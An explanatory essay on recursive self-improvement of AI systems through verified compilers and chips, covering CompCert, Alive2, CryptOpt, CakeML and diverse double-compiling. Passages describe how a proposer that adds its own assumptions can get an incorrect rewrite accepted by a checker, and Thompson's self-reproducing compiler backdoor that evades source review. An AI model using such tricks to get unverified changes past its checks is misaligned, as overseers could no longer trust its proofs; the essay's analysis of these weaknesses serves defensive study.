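# Can an AI system build provably correct, faster versions of itself?

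## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved AI system is better at producing the next improvement. People mostly use the phrase for machines that grow more intelligent, but a narrower form concerns only speed. An AI system is a program that runs on chips as machine code, which other programs, called compilers, produce. A system that could design compilers and chips better than people do could therefore speed itself up, then use the time it saved to look for the next speedup. Computer scientists also know how to prove, with software checking every step, that one program behaves exactly as another does. A system that combined the two skills would keep getting faster, with a guarantee each time that its behaviour had not changed. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what "itself" means and on what a proof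 can cover.

### Compilers and chips

Programmers write source code, text that people can read, in a language such as C. A processor executes machine code, a long list of very simple instructions (add these two numbers, fetch that one from memory). A compiler takes source code and produces machine code. Many different lists of instructions do the same job, and an optimising compiler tries to find a fast one.

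In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described much of this craft as using more memory to save time. If a loop repeats an addition a thousand times, the compiler can write the addition out several times in a row, so that the processor checks less often whether the loop has finished. It can also store answers that the program would otherwise recompute. At the extreme, the whole program becomes an enormous table, and running it means looking up the result. None of these changes alters what the program computes. AI models depend on the same craft. Compilers such as XLA and Triton turn the description of a model into code for AI chips. Much of that code consists of GPU kernels, which are small programs that each perform one heavy operation, such as a matrix product.

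A chip begins as code too. Engineers describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies the values the circuit holds and how it computes the next values from the current ones at each tick of the clock. A synthesis tool, which is roughly a compiler for circuits, turns the RTL into a network of logic gates. Other tools place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them, and engineers check that signals arrive before the next tick. The design team then sends the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks from the design, uses them to pattern the silicon layer by layer, and delivers chips months later.

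A programmer who finds a bug in a compiler can often fix it and recompile the same day. Fixing a chip bug found after tape-out can take new masks and months more waiting, so chip designers have strong reasons to want proofs.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program or circuit must do. For example, the specification for a sorting program might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would meet the specification, because an empty list is never out of order.

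Anyone who wants a faster version of an existing program has a specification ready to hand. Write old(x) for what the old program returns on input x, and new(x) for what the new one returns. The specification is then

for every input x, new(x) = old(x).

Speed does not appear in the formula. Engineers normally just measure it.

A proof of correctness covers every input, whereas a test runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with the right ones. Suppose an optimiser replaces the expression (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x, which saves two operations. On a processor that stores numbers in eight bits, counting from 0 to 255 and then wrapping round to 0, a tester who tries every value from 0 to 100 will find that the two versions agree. But at x = 200, the old code doubles x to 400, which wraps round to 144, and then halves that to get 72. The new code returns 200. The two versions disagree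 on every x from 128 upward, which is half of all inputs.

With eight bits, a computer could try all 256 values. But a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years. A proof avoids this search by reasoning about x without fixing its value. For example, to prove that x + x can replace x × 2 on the eight-bit machine, it is enough to show that both equal the remainder of 2x after division by 256, whatever x is.

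Wrap-around errors have done real damage. Omohundro opened his talk with the Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff in 1996 because its flight software overflowed when converting a 64-bit value to 16 bits. He also gave an example of how little it helps to read code carefully. Fifteen researchers and graduate students examined a snippet of about 30 lines over some six months before anyone noticed that a rare ordering of events could make it fail.

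Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every input. Proofs about real software are far too long for people to check reliably by eye, so engineers write them in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks the finished proof with a small program that people have chosen to trust. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. This makes the method well suited to AI systems, because a reader can accept a proof that passes without trusting the system that wrote it.

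The guarantee depends on more than the checker. If someone modelled the eight-bit processor using ordinary arithmetic, where numbers have no upper limit, they could prove that (x × 2) ÷ 2 equals x. The checker would be right to accept the proof, but the program would still be wrong when x is 200. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the specification, the models of the language and the machine, and any unverified tools used along the way.

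### Three things "itself" can mean

The word "itself" is ambiguous here. Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that when a system rewrites itself repeatedly, most of its source code may be new after each generation, which makes it unclear what the "self" is. He suggested thinking instead of a system that builds a different system, one better at the same goals. A proof is easier to discuss with a more specific description, because people who talk about a machine making a faster version of itself may mean any of three situations.

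One example is a compiler that compiles itself. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. Suppose a team has an old, crude compiler and the source code of a new optimising one. The old compiler turns that source into a working program, A. A optimises well, but it runs slowly because a crude compiler produced its machine code. The team then uses A to compile the same source. The result, B, does exactly what A does, only faster. Compiling the source again with B produces only a copy of B, because A and B behave alike and so produce the same machine code from the same source. Compiler builders routinely check for this, since a mismatch means there is a bug somewhere. An optimiser that can work further on its own output may gain a little more speed. Yampolskiy imagines one that gains perhaps 20% the first time it is applied to itself, 3% the second time, and nothing after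 a few more, though these figures are illustrative, not measured.

Another example is an AI model that stays the same while the software and hardware it runs on improve. Training a model fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model then computes each response by doing arithmetic on the weights and the input. Engineers can leave the weights alone and replace the GPU kernels, the compiler or the chip, and the same model runs faster. If the model itself wrote those kernels or designed that chip, it has made a faster version of itself in a plain sense. Merely giving it more hardware would not count as recursive improvement under Yampolskiy's definition, because a system with more memory is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

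The last is a newly trained successor, a model with new weights and often a new architecture, whose makers want it to respond differently from its predecessor. Most current discussion of recursive self-improvement is about such successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines the term as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

The recompiled compiler and the unchanged model running on better code or chips are function-preserving speedups, meaning faster versions with the same input-output behaviour as the original. (For the model, this holds exactly only if the arithmetic rounds the same way.) The old version can serve as the specification, so one could try to prove that new(x) = old(x) for every input x. A newly trained model is a capability-changing successor. The formula is useless for it, because a model that corrected even one of its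 predecessor's mistakes would violate it.

A weaker requirement is that the new answer be at least as good as the old one on every input. Proving this would require a formal definition of "good" that covers legal advice, chip layouts and jokes, and nobody has one. Yampolskiy adds that general-purpose software may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to claim, let alone prove, that the new version is an improvement. Proofs of narrower properties may still be possible, but they would fall well short of proving that the successor is a better version of the old system.

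It would be a mistake to generalise too freely from compilers to language models, because language models have no equivalent of the programming language definition that specifies what a compiler's output must do. When programmers add a new optimisation to a compiler, it produces different machine code, so new(x) no longer literally equals old(x). But users don't care about the exact machine code as long as it behaves as the source program does, and the language definition determines what that behaviour is. Programmers can therefore improve a compiler's output as well as its speed without changing its specification.

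Developers can use a saving in computation to train the same model faster or to train a more capable successor. The programmer Simon Willison has quoted a statement from Anthropic that gives an example. If training a model takes 100 units of computation and someone finds a fourfold gain in efficiency, the company can train the same model with 25 units, or spend the full 100 on a more intelligent model that would previously have needed 400. So even if every speedup came with a proof, the saved computation could go towards training models about which nobody had proved anything.

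### From Good's machine to verified compilers

The idea is about as old as compilers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could start "designing an even better machine", and that an explosion would follow. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, or 1966 in some bibliographies), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good was interested in greater intelligence, of which speed is at most a part, and his argument does not require the new machine to behave as the old one did.

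Meanwhile, programmers had begun writing compilers that could compile themselves. NELIAC, in 1958, was the first high-level language with such a compiler. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote a LISP compiler in LISP, ran it inside an existing interpreter, and had it compile its own source code. Self-compiling compilers are now common, and they have not led to runaway self-improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, called the stronger idea "seed AI". In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: seed AI*, he claimed the term as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) then distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an unchanging improver works on a growing stock of material, as human brains of roughly fixed design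 have built up culture. In the strong kind, the improvements feed back into the improver's own intelligence. Yudkowsky put the optimising compiler at the bottom of his scale because it "tweaks assembly language but leaves the program constant". That was a defect for his purposes, but it is useful to anyone who wants a proof, because keeping the program constant gives the faster version a specification.

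Omohundro added the requirement of proof. He concluded in 2007 that software "should not be written by people". He wanted a synthesis system that would take a precisely specified problem, the probabilities of the cases the code would meet and a description of the hardware, and would produce "provably correct code" with the shortest possible expected running time. He used "self-improving system" to mean one that has formal models of its own program, programming language, logic and hardware, and can change every part of itself. He also described a hardware synthesis system, which would take a specified problem and an allowed technology, anything from a network of office PCs to individual atoms, and design the hardware and software together. He called only the software "provably correct". By his account, no such system existed yet, but he knew of at least five groups working on the idea.

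Omohundro could point to a theoretical result from 2002, when Marcus Hutter described an algorithm that, on large enough instances of any well-defined problem, runs within a factor of five of the fastest possible program. It spends nearly all its time running the best program found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another program is better. Omohundro conceded that this was not directly practical. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile, has the same problem. Yampolskiy classes it with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

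Nivel and Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, held that a system that programs itself has to proceed by experiment, because proofs of correctness are intractable. Yampolskiy himself worried that a proof applies only to particular source code, so every rewrite needs a new one, though he suspected that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than starting from scratch.

In 2026 Adam Chlipala, who works on verified compilers (compilers with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source does), proposed using compilers that compile themselves as a test bed for safe self-improvement. By then the loop that Good had imagined was closer. Anthropic reported that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though it wrote of an AI that develops its own successor, "We are not there yet". An interviewee named Yang was more cautious in Der Spiegel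 (2026), observing that humans still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. A proof checker could take over part of that judging for speedups that leave a system's function unchanged, but it cannot determine whether a new model is wiser than the last.

The title question combines four separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A system might write excellent GPU kernels without proving anything about them. It might also prove that every change it makes to itself is correct, but stop finding speedups after two rounds.

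1. Is the premise met? That is, do AI systems actually design compilers, GPU kernels and chips better than people do?
2. Can the system, or anyone, prove that the faster version behaves as the old one did, for programs and circuits of realistic size?
3. Does the proof deserve trust, given everything in its trusted base, and given that the system relying on it may also have written it?
4. How fast does the loop compound, and where does it stop?

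## How can a faster program be proved to do the same job?

The first proof that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs dates from 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. A verified compiler that engineers might use for serious work came about forty years later. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes that compiler, CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code, for a processor common in aircraft.

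Leroy's main method was to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it compiles. The alternative is to leave the optimiser unproved and check each faster program it produces. This suits AI systems better, because nobody can prove much about how a language model picks its suggestions. Both methods rely on the same theorem.

### What the theorem says

The equation new(x) = old(x) fits a program that takes one input and returns one result. Real programs also read and write while they run, and some crash or never stop. Leroy therefore defines a program's observable behaviour as whether it finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong", together with a record of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong when it does something the language gives no meaning to (undefined behaviour), such as reading past the end of an array.

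Let p be a source program. Semantic preservation is then the following statement:

if compile(p) succeeds with output a, and p has no undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of a is an observable behaviour of p.

The statement covers only one direction because a compiler must be able to drop behaviours. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so p may have several permitted behaviours, and the compiler picks one. The compiler may also delete a division whose result p never uses. If that was a division by zero, the compiled program a keeps running where p would have gone wrong.

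Like the equation, the theorem does not cover speed, so a may be slower than p. Leroy points out that even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

### Proving one pass of a compiler

CompCert works in 14 passes, each of which makes one kind of change. One pass is register allocation. Early in compilation, a program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots on which it does arithmetic, so the compiler has to make variables share them. Here is a small program before and after the pass, where a starts in register R1 and b in R2.

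| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t1 ← a + b | R1 ← R1 + R2 |
| 2 | t2 ← t1 × 8 | R1 ← R1 × 8 |
| 3 | t3 ← t2 + b | R1 ← R1 + R2 |
| 4 | return t3 | return R1 |

The proof relies on the claim that every variable *that the program may still read* equals its register. The same claim about all variables would be false. Suppose a is 5 and b is 2. After step 1, t1 and R1 are both 7. In the original program a is still 5, but no register holds a 5 any more. This does no harm, because nothing reads a after step 1.

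Leroy's proof shows that if this relation holds before a step, it also holds after it. Suppose an instruction reads some variables and stores a result in t. Since the instruction reads those variables, the relation guarantees that their registers hold the same values, so both programs compute the same result, and t matches its register afterwards. Any other variable the program still needs matched its register before the step, and still does, because the compiler never gives t the register of a variable still in use. The relation holds at the start, when both programs have just received the same inputs, so it holds for as long as they run. Both programs also produce the same outputs, since they compute them from matching values.

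This is a simulation proof, and it shows that a has the behaviour of p. The theorem is the converse, that any behaviour of a is also a behaviour of p. It follows because CompCert's languages are deterministic, meaning that a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so a has no behaviour other than p's.

The passes then combine easily. Suppose one pass turns p into q and the next turns q into a. If p has no undefined behaviour, neither does q, so the second pass's guarantee applies, and every behaviour of a is a behaviour of q and hence of p. The same reasoning covers a long series of speedups. If each version comes with a proof relating it to the version before, every behaviour of the hundredth is a behaviour of the first.

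The CompCert development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Proof made up 76% of those lines, and the compiler's algorithms only 14%.

### How a solver finds a mistake

For short pieces of code, software can often determine whether the faster version does the same job, without a person writing the proof. For example, if x is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which wraps round at 2³², an optimiser might replace x × 8 with x shifted left three places, which is usually quicker. The shift moves every bit up three positions, drops the three that fall off the top and puts zeros at the bottom.

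To see that this is right for every x, let h be the number formed by the top three bits and r the number formed by the other 29, so that x = 2²⁹h + r. Then 8x = 2³²h + 8r. Wrapping round removes 2³²h and leaves 8r. The shift discards h and moves r up three places, which also gives 8r.

Replacing (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x also fails here, as it did on eight bits. When x = 2³¹, doubling gives 2³², which wraps to 0, and halving that gives 0 instead of x.

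An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can find that value by itself. It treats the bits of x as 32 unknowns, x₀ to x₃₁, and searches for values that make the two versions differ. Doubling moves each bit up one place and loses x₃₁. Halving moves the others back down and puts a 0 at the top. The result matches x except that bit 31 is always 0, so the versions differ exactly when x₃₁ is 1. Setting the other bits to 0 gives x = 2³¹. For the shift, the two versions produce the same bits in the same places, so the solver can establish that no values make them differ, which proves the replacement correct.

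Whether a rewrite is correct also depends on how the language is defined. The C standard leaves overflow of signed integers undefined, so a C compiler may replace (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x when x is signed. The two expressions differ only when x × 2 overflows, and the theorem doesn't cover programs whose behavior is undefined. CompCert's definition of C specifies the result of a signed overflow, so under that definition the same rewrite would be a bug.

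### Checking each result instead

Translation validation means checking each output of an untrusted optimiser. It needs a proof that if the checker accepts a program and its optimised version, the optimised version preserves the original's behaviour. A compiler can then run the optimiser, pass the result to the checker, and report an error unless the checker accepts it. Leroy shows that this compiler satisfies the same theorem as one proved correct throughout, however bad the optimiser is.

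CompCert itself does this for the hardest part of register allocation. Finding a good way for variables to share registers is difficult, but it is easy to check that no two variables in use at the same time have the same register. So Leroy left the search to unproved code and proved only the check.

LLVM, a compiler used for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, has about 2.6 million lines of code. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) considered it impractical to prove all of that correct, so they built a tool that compares a piece of code before and after LLVM optimises it. As Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, the tool uses a one-way test called refinement, much like Leroy's, and either proves that the new code passes or gives inputs on which the code fails.

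The direction matters even for very simple code. In LLVM, an uninitialised variable may yield a different value each time the program reads it. If x is uninitialised, x + x can be odd, because the two reads may differ, whereas x × 2 is always even. An optimiser may therefore replace x + x with x × 2, which removes some behaviours. It must not do the reverse unless it knows that x has a fixed value.

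Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs, of which developers had fixed 28 by the time of the paper. Some were ordinary mistakes, but others arose because LLVM's documentation was vague. It allowed at least five readings of how one instruction should treat certain undefined values, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. The developers had to agree on a specification before anyone could say which code was wrong.

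Alive2 gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert. It examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss a bug that appears only in later ones, and its users have to trust both the tool and its solver. It also works on LLVM's internal code, so it doesn't check the final translation to assembly. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues) extends the method to that stage for Arm processors.

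### Searching for faster code

Once a checker is available, the optimiser doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker can reject wrong programs. Ordinary compilers apply improvements that people have written, while a superoptimiser searches through possible programs for a faster one that does the same job. Massalin, who coined the word in 1987, enumerated short programs and tested them. The search took several hours to reach programs of 12 instructions, and the tests could let wrong programs through.

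STOKE (Schkufza and colleagues, 2013) makes random changes to a program and scores each candidate on speed and correctness. It may pass through incorrect programs before it reaches a good one, and it verifies the final result. Souper enumerates replacements for short pieces of LLVM code and uses a solver to check them. This is slow: *Iago*, a 2025 talk by Mukherjee and Regehr, puts the time for SQLite, a database program of about 54,000 lines, at roughly 24 hours on 128 processor cores.

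*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines random search with a checker that was itself verified in a proof assistant. It applies this method to the arithmetic of elliptic-curve cryptography, which helps secure web connections. This arithmetic is done modulo a large prime, on numbers too large for one register, and programmers had often written it by hand in assembly because compilers handled it poorly. An earlier system, Fiat Cryptography, could already generate such routines with a proof of correctness. All major web browsers include its code, according to Chlipala, who worked on both projects. But its proof covered only the steps down to a simple intermediate program, which an ordinary C compiler then translated into machine code.

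CryptOpt replaces the C compiler. It starts with a randomly chosen assembly version of the routine, then changes either the order of two operations or the instruction that performs one of them (a multiplication by 8 might become a shift). It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one if it is no slower. Each run tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting versions, then another 180,000 on the best result.

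The checker then compares the winner with Fiat Cryptography's intermediate program. It steps through both programs using symbols in place of numbers, and gives each expression a name. Before naming a sum, it puts the terms in a standard order, so u + v and v + u get the same name. It has similar rules for other operations. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq that if the two programs' outputs get the same names, the outputs are equal for every input.

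Across nine kinds of arithmetic and ten processors, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code from GCC 12.1.0 and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang 15.0.6, two leading C compilers at their highest optimisation settings. The gains varied widely, as these results for multiplication show. A figure below 1 means CryptOpt's code was slower.

| Arithmetic for | Speed relative to Clang | Speed relative to GCC |
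|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 (used by Bitcoin) | 1.80 | 2.62 |
| P-256 | 1.70 | 2.61 |
| Curve25519 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Curve448 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| P-521 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

The last two routines have more than 500 instructions. Kuepper and colleagues suspect that one small change to a program that long affects its running time too little to guide the search.

The theorem does not cover running time, which also matters for security in cryptography because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a computation takes. Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that their changes never make a branch or a memory address depend on a secret.

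### Why the proposer needs no trust

CryptOpt's search works without any understanding of cryptography. As with a proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the faster program. A poor language model would waste time on candidates that fail, but a correct checker would reject any wrong program it produced.

Mukherjee and Regehr built Iago, in which a language model proposes improvements to LLVM code and Alive2 checks them. The model often wrote code with the wrong syntax or the wrong meaning. Showing it the parser's error messages helped with syntax, but showing it inputs on which its code failed did "not work, at all". It did help to remove the constants from a failed proposal and have a solver find ones that made it correct. Iago found 7.4% fewer improvements than Souper, but 35.7% of its results were new.

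The guarantee holds only if someone other than the proposer sets the specification, including its assumptions, and the proposer supplies only the candidate program. In one of their examples, the original code tested whether every 1 bit of x was also a 1 bit of y, while the proposed replacement tested whether x equals y. These tests give different results when x = 0 and y = 1. However, the proposal added an assumption that x equals y, and the replacement is valid under that assumption. A bounded checker such as Alive2 could also accept an incorrect replacement if a loop goes wrong only after the last repetition it examines.

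A compiler can improve itself this way, at least in part. *Dataflow Analyses and Compiler Optimizations that Use Them, for Free*, a post on Regehr's blog, proposes joining a superoptimiser to a tool that generalises its discoveries. A general form of the shift example would replace multiplication by any power of two with a shift. The post calls this a "fully automated self-improvement loop", but only for the part of the compiler that rewrites short instruction sequences. Even there, rules that are each correct can keep the compiler from ever finishing, for example if it keeps applying one that turns A into B and another that turns B into A. Mukherjee and Regehr ran into termination problems when they added their discoveries to LLVM.

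### What no checker can do

No checker can take any two programs and always answer correctly whether they behave the same. If one existed, we could write a program D that contains the checker and, by a known programming trick, a copy of D's own source code. D runs the checker to test whether D behaves the same as a program that always prints 0. D then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no, so the checker is wrong either way.

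Real checkers get around this by sometimes rejecting equivalent programs. A system that used such a checker on its own speedups would miss some correct ones, but it would not adopt a wrong one.

CryptOpt's routines have no loops or branches, and each works on a fixed number of bits, so in principle one could try every input. In practice there are far too many inputs, and Kuepper and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers struggled with the large numbers these routines handle. They therefore designed the search and the checker together. The search makes only changes that should preserve behaviour, and the checker has rules for exactly those kinds of change. They expected every check to succeed unless the search had a bug. Average checking time ranged from 0.06 seconds to about five minutes, depending on the routine.

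By contrast, STOKE, which has no built-in knowledge of this kind of code, failed to produce a correct routine from scratch in over three days. When given compiled code to improve, it succeeded on only one routine, and its version was 73% slower than CryptOpt's. But CryptOpt's approach is narrow. Its search will never discover a new algorithm, because neither half of the system can express one.

### What verification costs in speed

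A proof adds no instructions to the finished program, so verified code is slower only where nobody has yet proved correct the optimisations that would make it faster. In Leroy's 2009 measurements on a 2 GHz PowerPC G5, CompCert's code was more than twice as fast as GCC 4.0.1's with optimisation switched off. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower at the second. Leroy had to assemble his own small set of test programs and cautioned against firm conclusions. He says CompCert used textbook techniques from the early 1990s, so one would expect roughly the same gap even without proofs.

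CryptOpt's advantage over expert programmers is smaller than its advantage over compilers. When Kuepper and colleagues put its routines inside complete elliptic-curve computations, one hand-optimised version from the OpenSSL library sped up from 530,000 processor cycles to 524,000, but another slowed from 455,000 to 461,000. The best hand-written code took 452,000. On Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors, though, CryptOpt's versions were the fastest tested. Kuepper and colleagues expected programmers to optimise their code for the new hardware eventually, but adapting CryptOpt's code only required running the search again.

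Amazon Web Services (AWS) has replaced some of its cryptographic code with hand-tuned assembly that has machine-checked proofs. AWS (2024) reported that this made RSA signing, a common way of authenticating messages, 30% to 80% faster on its Graviton2 processor. It also reported that the main Curve25519 operation went from 6,497 to 12,868 per second on the same processor. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports speedups of 2.08 to 2.78 times on Graviton processors for newer code designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A superoptimiser called SLOTHY rearranged the assembly for this newer code before engineers verified it.

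These are the developers' own figures, and they compare new code with older code. Much of the gain therefore comes from new tuning unrelated to the proofs. AWS says in *An unexpected discovery* that verified code has often turned out faster than the code it replaced, partly because fixing bugs sometimes speeds a program up, and partly because proofs gave its engineers the confidence to try further optimisations. The second explanation seems more important for heavily rearranged assembly, which is very hard to check by reading.

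## What happens when a verified compiler compiles itself?

A verified compiler's correctness theorem covers every program it compiles, including its own source code. When the compiler compiles itself, the new copy is therefore correct too, and so is every later copy made by repeating the process. Chlipala proposed a test bed based on this property in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. However, an ordinary compiler gets faster only the first time it compiles itself.

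### Why correctness carries through every round

A *correct build* is a piece of machine code that works as a correct compiler, meaning that the code it produces from any program p behaves as p does. Let B₀ be a correct build, and let S₁ be the source code of a compiler, written in the language that B₀ compiles. Suppose someone has proved that any program that behaves as S₁ does is a correct compiler. Let B₁ be the result of compiling S₁ with B₀.

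Suppose B₀, a correct build of a compiler, compiles S₁, the source code of a compiler that has been proved correct. Because B₀ is correct, the resulting build, B₁, behaves as S₁ does. The proof about S₁ shows that anything that behaves this way is a correct compiler, so B₁ is correct and can compile the source in the next round. By induction, every later build is also correct, provided each round's source has been proved correct.

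The proof about S₁ probably needed specialised mathematics about what programs mean. Chlipala points out that the later steps need none of it, because they use only the fact that the previous build preserves behaviour. One proof covers every round until someone changes the source. The new source then needs a new proof, but nobody has to examine the machine code.

The weak point is B₀. If an ordinary, unproved compiler produced it, a bug in that compiler may have made B₀ incorrect, and then we can conclude nothing about B₁. CompCert can't avoid this problem by compiling itself, because it compiles C but is written in Rocq's own language. Someone would have to rewrite it in C and prove that the rewrite was faithful. Fiat Cryptography can't compile itself either, because the part of Rocq's language it compiles is too small to write a compiler in.

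### How CakeML got its first build

CakeML is a programming language closely based on Standard ML, with a verified compiler that can compile itself. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues reported what they believed was the first verified compiler to do so. They produced B₀ without an existing compiler by running their own inside a proof assistant, HOL4.

A proof assistant such as HOL4 can calculate by proving equations. For example, the factorial function is defined by fac 0 = 1 and fac (n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac n. To find fac 3, HOL4 keeps replacing expressions with equal ones until no "fac" remains, which gives the theorem fac 3 = 6. The CakeML team defined their compiler, called compile below, as a much larger function of the same kind.

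Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, explains how three theorems then fit together:

1. For every program p, compile(p) behaves as p does.
2. A particular CakeML program, S, carries out the function compile. A tool translated the function's definition into S, which came to 247 declarations, and proved that the two agree.
3. compile(S) = B, where B is a specific list of instructions. HOL4 derived this in the same way as fac 3 = 6.

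Substituting S for p in the first theorem shows that B behaves like S. By the second theorem, S carries out compile, so B does too. In the 2014 version, B consisted of instructions for a simple imaginary machine, and a further verified step translated them into machine code for ordinary PC processors.

This is a slow way to run a compiler, because each step of the calculation is also a step in a proof. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, did the same with a new optimising compiler. Translating the function into S took about 9 hours, and working out compile(S) took another 24 to 30 hours. To save time, they reduced slightly how often the compiler copies small functions into the places that call them. They also used an ordinary program outside HOL4 to choose the registers, and had HOL4 check the choices.

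The result has two gaps. One is that the theorem lets a compiled program stop early with an out-of-memory error, because CakeML programs can use lists and numbers of any size but real computers have limited memory. Myreen calls this "an irritating get-out clause" in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (2021). Taken literally, the theorem would allow a compiler whose output always stopped immediately with that error. The project has since found a way to prove limits on how much memory particular programs use.

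The other gap is that Tan and colleagues used the correctness theorem only once, to show that the compiled compiler produces the same output as `compile`. They had not proved that when this compiler writes out a program, and a computer loads and runs it, the program behaves as its source does. They thought such a proof would add little without a formal model of linking and loading, the steps that prepare machine code to run. The 2014 version had included such a result, because it ran the programs it compiled inside itself.

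CakeML is still in development. Its latest compiler produces code for six kinds of processor, according to the project's website. *A minimalistic verified bootstrapped compiler (proof pearl)* (Myreen, 2021) shows that the method also works for a much smaller compiler, meant to be as simple and clear as possible.

### Why the speed doesn't compound

Let S be the source code of a deterministic compiler, and write compile(p) for the one output that S prescribes for the program p. Let A be any machine code that behaves as S does, and use A to compile S:

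B₁ = A(S) = compile(S).

B₁ also behaves as S does, so when it compiles S in turn, the result is

B₁(S) = compile(S) = B₁.

This is why compiling a compiler a second time produces only a copy. Suppose A takes 60 seconds to compile S because a crude compiler produced A, and B₁ takes 20. Every later build also takes 20 seconds. A's speed doesn't affect theirs, because A doesn't appear in compile(S).

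CakeML's history fits this pattern. Kumar and colleagues compared programs compiled by the first version with the same programs run by the interpreter for OCaml, a related language. An interpreter executes a program without first turning it into machine code and is usually slow. CakeML's code was 2.2 times as fast as the interpreter on one small test, but only 0.4 to 0.6 times as fast on the other three. The compiler had already compiled itself, and doing so again would have changed nothing. Its code became faster when people redesigned the compiler almost entirely and proved the new design correct. Myreen says the second version's code runs at a speed "in the same ballpark" as code from established compilers for similar languages.

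Adding an optimisation to the source makes a further gain possible. The build that first compiles the new source lacks the optimisation, so the full gain again takes two rounds, after which recompiling brings no more improvement.

The optimisation may not make the compiler itself faster. It takes time to run and adds code that the compiler must compile whenever it compiles itself, so the compiler can become slower even as the programs it produces become faster. The optimisation also needs a proof, which can be a modest job because the proofs of a compiler's passes combine, and only the new pass needs a new one. Students have added optimisations to CakeML, for example. But a person or an AI system still has to think of each optimisation and prove it correct.

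### Clean source code and a dirty compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, explained why it matters so much where the first build came from in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that someone has altered to secretly add a backdoor to another program. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code and adds the alteration to each new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the original source. Anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong with it, but every new build of the compiler will still contain the alteration.

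This breaks the base case of the induction, since B₀ is not a correct build. Even a flawless proof about S₁ then guarantees nothing about B₁. The routine check of compiling the compiler twice and comparing the results doesn't help, because a tampered compiler reproduces itself as exactly as an untampered one.

One answer, diverse double-compiling, uses the fixed-point argument to check a suspect build, Q, supposedly made by compiling S with itself. An unrelated compiler, T, first compiles S. The result will probably look nothing like Q, because T generates code in its own way, but if T compiled S correctly, the result behaves as S specifies. That result then compiles S again. By the fixed-point argument, this must produce B₁, however T generates code. If Q has not been tampered with, it is also B₁, so the two should match bit for bit.

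If they don't match, either someone has tampered with Q or the cause is more innocent, such as a bug in T or a compiler that isn't fully deterministic. T can be slow and crude, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. The method has worked even on GCC, a very large compiler. However, a match shows only that Q corresponds to its source code, so any bug in S will also be in Q.

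The other answer to Thompson's trick is a proof that reaches machine code, which also deals with bugs in S. Kumar observes that the trick depends on using an already contaminated compiler to build the next one, whereas the CakeML team computed compile(S) inside HOL4. An attacker would have to corrupt HOL4 or the step that copies the machine code out of it. Checking the proof with a different proof assistant could guard against a corrupted HOL4, though Kumar found these proofs too large to export easily.

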